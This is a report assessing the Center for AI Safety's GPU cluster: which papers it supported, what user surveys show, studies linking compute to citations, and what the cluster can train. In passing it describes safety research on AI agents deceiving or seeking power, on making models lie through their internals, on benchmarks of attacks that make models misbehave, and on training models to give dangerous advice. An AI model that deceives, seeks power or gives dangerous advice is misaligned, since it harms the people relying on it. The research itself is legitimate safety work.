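The nine include some of the best-known papers on the list. MACHIAVELLI is a benchmark with 13 measures of how ethically AI agents behave, including whether they deceive others or seek power. DecodingTrust tests GPT models for toxicity, bias, privacy and other aspects of trustworthiness, and it won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS 2023, a leading machine learning conference. DecodingTrust is only partly CAIS's work. Its 19 authors on the list start with Bo Li and include Dawn Song, another of the cluster's collaborators.

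Representation Engineering adjusts a model's internal state to make it more honest or less inclined to seek power. CAIS called it the first paper to make models lie or tell the truth by controlling their internals. That claim is too strong, because Kenneth Li and colleagues had changed models' internal activity to get more truthful answers earlier in 2023. Todd and colleagues cite Li's paper, as do Casper and colleagues.

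HarmBench, from 2024, is a standard set of tests for how well models resist attempts to make them misbehave. According to the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), the US and UK AI Safety Institutes relied on it when they tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. Several other listed papers, from CAIS and from outside groups, examine weaknesses in models' safeguards.

CAIS's yearly reviews present these four papers as the organization's own research, separately from the cluster. The examples listed for the cluster include work on the reversal curse, latent adversarial training and negative preference optimization. The copy of the 2024 review that CAIS posted on the Effective Altruism Forum adds two more, one on editing facts in a language model called Mamba and one, co-authored by Bau, on editing concepts in image generators. These examples are a better guide than the full list to what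 the cluster did for other people.

### What the acknowledgments add

Four of the five outside papers described above thank CAIS, which is useful evidence because the thanks come from the researchers who used the GPUs. Zhang and colleagues credit the "Center for AI Safety Compute Cluster" and also thank a colleague for sharing his GPUs. Casper and colleagues did their work "in part" with computing from CAIS. Todd and colleagues thank CAIS for providing computing resources, and Berglund and colleagues thank it for "hardware support".

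None of the four papers reports GPU-hours, but their methods suggest roughly how much compute they needed. Zhang and colleagues ran all their TOFU experiments on two A100s, which is about what full retraining of a 7-billion-weight model requires. Todd and colleagues tested attention heads one at a time. The largest Llama 2 model has 5,120 heads, so testing them all on 100 prompts would take more than half a million runs. The compute needed for work like this depends more on the number of runs than on the size of each run.

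CAIS can't have supplied all the computing for the reversal curse paper. The main GPT-3 results came from OpenAI's service, for which OpenAI gave credits, so the cluster was most likely used for the experiments on Llama models. The largest Llama model the team fine-tuned has about 30 billion weights. Fully retraining a model that size takes about six A100s, so it fits on one of the cluster's nodes.

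The lie detector paper is the exception, because in its 2023 version Pacchiardi and colleagues thank three people for feedback and don't mention CAIS or any other source of GPUs. They fine-tuned a Llama model of the same size, so somebody must have provided hardware. CAIS probably did, since the paper is on its list and Evans's group had access.

CAIS's own researchers drew on its computing too. *Safetywashing* (2024) thanks Andriy Novykov for support with computing resources at CAIS.

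Papers from 2025 and 2026 that credit the cluster are hard to find. Some may well exist, particularly from the Schmidt Sciences grantees, because acknowledgments are difficult to search. Safety researchers outside the big companies can also now get compute elsewhere. For example, *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), from the nonprofit group Geodesic Research, credits Isambard, a University of Bristol cluster that the team used through the UK AI Security Institute. Geodesic's funding comes from Coefficient Giving, which was CAIS's largest known donor under its old name.

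## How much difference did the cluster make?

By November 2023, nine months after the launch, around 200 people had joined the cluster. They were working on 63 projects and had produced 32 papers, according to the Center for AI Safety. In December 2024 it counted around 350 researchers and 109 papers, 77 of them from that year. The papers had more than 4,000 citations in total.

In May 2026, the cluster's web page still gave older, lower totals of about 100 papers and over 2,500 citations. The 2024 review has better figures, though they are two years old.

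All these totals measure activity. CAIS doesn't explain what it means by supporting a paper, so a paper with a single experiment run on the cluster may count as much as one whose experiments were all run there. It is harder to know what these 350 people would have done without free GPUs.

### The user survey

CAIS's most direct evidence of how much the cluster mattered is a 2023 survey of its users. Of the labs that replied, 70% said their project would not have been possible "in its current scope" without the cluster. The other 30% said the cluster significantly sped up their research.

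CAIS did not publish how many labs it surveyed or how many replied. If ten replied, the 70% would be seven labs, and three different answers would have changed it to 40% or 100%. Other computing centers publish these numbers. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, which runs supercomputers at a US national laboratory, heard from 786 of 1,508 users in 2023, or 52%. FASRC, Harvard's research computing group, heard from 195 of more than 2,000 active users in 2024, or under 10%. If CAIS's response rate was closer to Harvard's, the replies may have come mainly from the labs that depended on the cluster most.

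The two percentages add up to 100, so no lab said the cluster made little difference. That would be surprising in a survey of all users, since some of the work on CAIS's list needed only two GPUs. Either labs with such small projects didn't reply, or the form didn't offer that answer.

Users also had reasons to rate the cluster generously, since they were answering the organization that gave them free access to it, and many would have wanted to keep using it. Even an honest lab can only guess what it would have done without the cluster.

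The phrase "in its current scope" makes the 70% figure less impressive. A lab that expects 16 GPUs plans a project that needs them. Without them, it might have tested three models instead of twelve, or trained a small set of extra weights instead of the whole model. The lab could truthfully say that the project would have been impossible in its current scope without the cluster, even though it might have reached most of the same findings anyway.

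A comparison group would help a good deal, and the labs CAIS turned down in 2023 might serve as one if there were enough of them. CAIS could compare what those labs published over the next two years with the work of the labs it accepted. Because CAIS selected labs with stronger records, the fairest comparison would be between those that only just got in and those that only just missed out. This would take someone a few weeks, and CAIS would learn more from it than from another survey.

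### Is computing what holds researchers back?

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology surveyed AI researchers in the United States in mid-2022, the year before the cluster opened. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports 410 complete and 123 partial responses. Two thirds of the people who finished the survey worked in academia. 90% rated talent as very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project, while 52% said the same of large amounts of compute. If their budget doubled, about half said they would hire people first, and about a fifth said they would buy computing first.

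Over the previous two years, 43% had never rejected a project because they lacked compute, but 76% had revised one for that reason at least sometimes. Researchers who run short of GPUs seem to shrink their projects more often than they give them up. CAIS's users may well have been in the same position.

People who already used the most compute worried most about getting enough of it, and academics among these heavy users worried more than any other group. A free cluster for all AI researchers would therefore help a minority a lot but do little for most researchers. CAIS preferred projects on large language models, so its cluster probably served that minority.

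The Georgetown survey has its own weaknesses. The 533 people who responded are less than 2% of the roughly 31,000 on the team's list. They also answered before ChatGPT came out and before academics had many large open models to work on, so the need for GPUs has very likely grown since.

When Gelles and colleagues asked which kinds of government help would be useful, 325 respondents chose grants and 268 chose computing (they could choose more than one). Researchers probably prefer grants because they can pay for students as well as GPUs. Giving away GPUs makes most sense when the recipients would have spent the money on GPUs anyway and the giver can rent them for less. Some respondents also worried about the work of moving to an unfamiliar system and asked for technical staff to help, which CAIS provided.

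### Do more GPUs lead to better papers?

*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied about 5,900 papers that eight leading conferences accepted from 2022 to 2024. All were about foundation models, which are large general-purpose models such as GPT and Llama. The study used a language model to extract the hardware details from each paper. Only about one paper in six gave the number of GPUs, so it also surveyed 229 first authors.

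The median paper used four GPUs, and the median project in the survey took 123 days. In November 2023 CAIS had 63 projects and an advertised 256 GPUs, which is also about four each. Many labs can buy four GPUs with an ordinary grant, so a typical project doesn't need a shared cluster. But a few papers used far more than the rest, which raised the average to 46 GPUs, and a cluster matters most for projects like those. Actual GPU use was probably somewhat higher, since 46% of the authors whose answers the team could check had used more GPUs than their papers reported.

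The papers in this study had 40 citations on average, with a median of 8. The 109 papers CAIS counted in 2024 averaged about 37, which is a good result because most were less than a year old and not all had been accepted by a leading conference. However, the few very well-known papers that CAIS's own staff co-wrote probably account for much of that average.

Hao and colleagues found that citations correlated only modestly with the number of GPUs and more strongly with total computing speed. They recommend shared, affordable computing, mainly so that researchers with few resources can take part.

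Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, looked at 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language research. They measured GPU capability by taking the largest set of GPUs each paper reported and multiplying the number of GPUs by the top speed of each. They ranked papers by citations against others from the same year and topic. Among 2,194 papers from 2020 to 2023, those with ten times the GPU capability ranked 3.5 percentile points higher on average, after adjusting for factors such as conference and team size. GPU capability explained only an additional 0.4% of the variation in rank. With a different citation ranking, the difference was 1.3 points and could easily have been chance.

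Even the 3.5 points may not be an effect of the GPUs, because well-funded labs have both more hardware and better-known authors. In a slightly smaller sample, the estimate fell from 3.1 to 2.7 points when the team also adjusted for factors such as the earlier citations of authors and institutions. The estimate could also be too low, because the measure of computing is rough. It doesn't distinguish a lab that runs eight GPUs for an hour from one that runs the same eight for three months.

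Both studies suggest that giving more GPUs to a lab that already has enough will do little to increase its citations. They can't show what happens when a lab has too few, because projects dropped for lack of GPUs never become papers and so aren't in the data. CAIS set up the cluster for those projects. Citations are also a poor measure of whether a paper makes AI safer.

### Computing per paper

In the 22 months from February 2023 through November 2024, 256 GPUs could have supplied about 4.1 million GPU-hours, or about 38,000 for each of the 109 papers. This is an upper limit on the average, because it assumes that the cluster was at full size from the first day and that no GPU was ever idle. The total also includes time used by projects that failed or had not yet led to a paper.

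When the Center for AI Safety (2023) posted its yearly review on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter asked for its total spending in 2023 to better judge its cost-effectiveness. For the cluster, a rough estimate is that CAIS spent about $51,000 per paper, if the cluster cost as much in the first 11 months of 2024 as the estimated $2.8 million in 2023.

A ceiling of 38,000 GPU-hours is high for an academic paper. Four GPUs running nonstop for 123 days use about 11,800. Some language model papers need much less: *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) used around 1,000 hours on A100s, and *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) used about 153. These are only two examples, and both used A100s with half as much memory as CAIS's. Still, the gap is so wide that either a few large projects used most of CAIS's hours or many GPUs were idle much of the time, and both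 are likely.

In the study by Chen and colleagues, the top fifth of papers had 84% to 90% of all the reported GPU capability. If CAIS's users used all their GPU-hours and divided them as unevenly, 22 papers took roughly 160,000 each and the other 87 took between 5,000 and 8,000 each. A lab with its own four A100s could supply the smaller amount in two to three months. On these assumptions, the cluster made a few large projects possible and saved the others some waiting. CAIS could check this easily, since Slurm can record the GPU-hours of every job.

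### What 80 A100s can do in 2026

The current cluster has 6.4 terabytes of GPU memory; the original had 20.5. The limits below assume that a model needs two bytes per weight to run and 16 to retrain fully.

| Weights in the model | Memory to run it | Memory to retrain it fully | Can 80 A100s retrain it? | Can 256? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 0.14 TB | 1.1 TB | Yes | Yes |
| 120 billion | 0.24 TB | 1.9 TB | Yes | Yes |
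| 550 billion | 1.1 TB | 8.8 TB | No | Yes |
| 1 trillion | 2 TB | 16 TB | No | Yes |

By this rule, 80 GPUs can retrain a model with at most 400 billion weights. The practical limit is lower, because training also needs memory for activations, the intermediate results that the model produces as it processes text. The largest open models now have a trillion weights or more, so the current cluster cannot fully retrain them.

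A group needs far less memory if it trains only a small set of extra weights. This takes little more memory than running the model, so the group could adapt a trillion-weight model on 80 GPUs. If it also compresses the original weights to half a byte each, they take up 0.5 terabytes and fit on a single node.

Speed is less of a problem for models that do fit. Training takes about six calculations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word). Retraining a 70-billion-weight model on 600 million tokens takes about 560 GPU-hours if the A100s reach 40% of their top speed, which is a reasonable assumption for a well-run job. A group using the whole cluster would finish in seven hours.

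Most academic work on language models is still small enough for this cluster. Chen and colleagues found that the median paper in 2025 reported GPU capability equal to four A100s. Of the papers that reported a GPU count, only 12% used nine or more, so the experiments in nearly all the others could probably run on one of CAIS's nodes.

Safety researchers still sometimes need larger models, because a method that works at one size may not work at another. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* trained models on documents that linked bad behavior to a made-up word, with the aim that they would behave well whenever the word was absent. It then trained them to give dangerous advice. In a model with 120 billion weights, the method cut the rate of bad behavior on unfamiliar tests from 41% to 17%. It did not work reliably in a model with 30 billion weights. In one with 550 billion, it helped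 on the unfamiliar tests but made no notable difference to the dangerous advice itself. The settings were tuned only for the middle model, so the differences may not be due to size. To find out, a group could have fully retrained the largest model on CAIS's original cluster, but could not do so on the present one.

### Other free computing

That team wrote that its work would not have been possible without Isambard-AI, the cluster it used through the UK AI Security Institute. The UK government pays for Isambard-AI, according to the acknowledgments in *Placing the Control Plane* (2026). That paper also used Zenith, a Cambridge supercomputer in the same national program.

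The United States is piloting a National AI Research Resource, or NAIRR, which gives researchers and teachers free computing, data and access to models. Columbia University's guide for applicants, *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, lists research on AI safety, reliability, security and privacy as one of the pilot's focus areas. Projects should take no more than 12 months, and researchers have to publish their results openly. The openness rule suits most academics but may be awkward for a team that finds a new way to remove a model's safeguards and wants to tell the developer first.

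Neither Isambard-AI nor the NAIRR pilot was available when CAIS opened its cluster in February 2023. A lab that CAIS turned away then had fewer alternatives than a lab that cannot apply today, so each free GPU-hour probably made more difference in the first year than it would now. But the NAIRR pilot is for researchers in the United States, so it does not help groups like those CAIS supported in Zurich, Tübingen and South Korea. New groups in such places probably lost the most when CAIS stopped taking applications.
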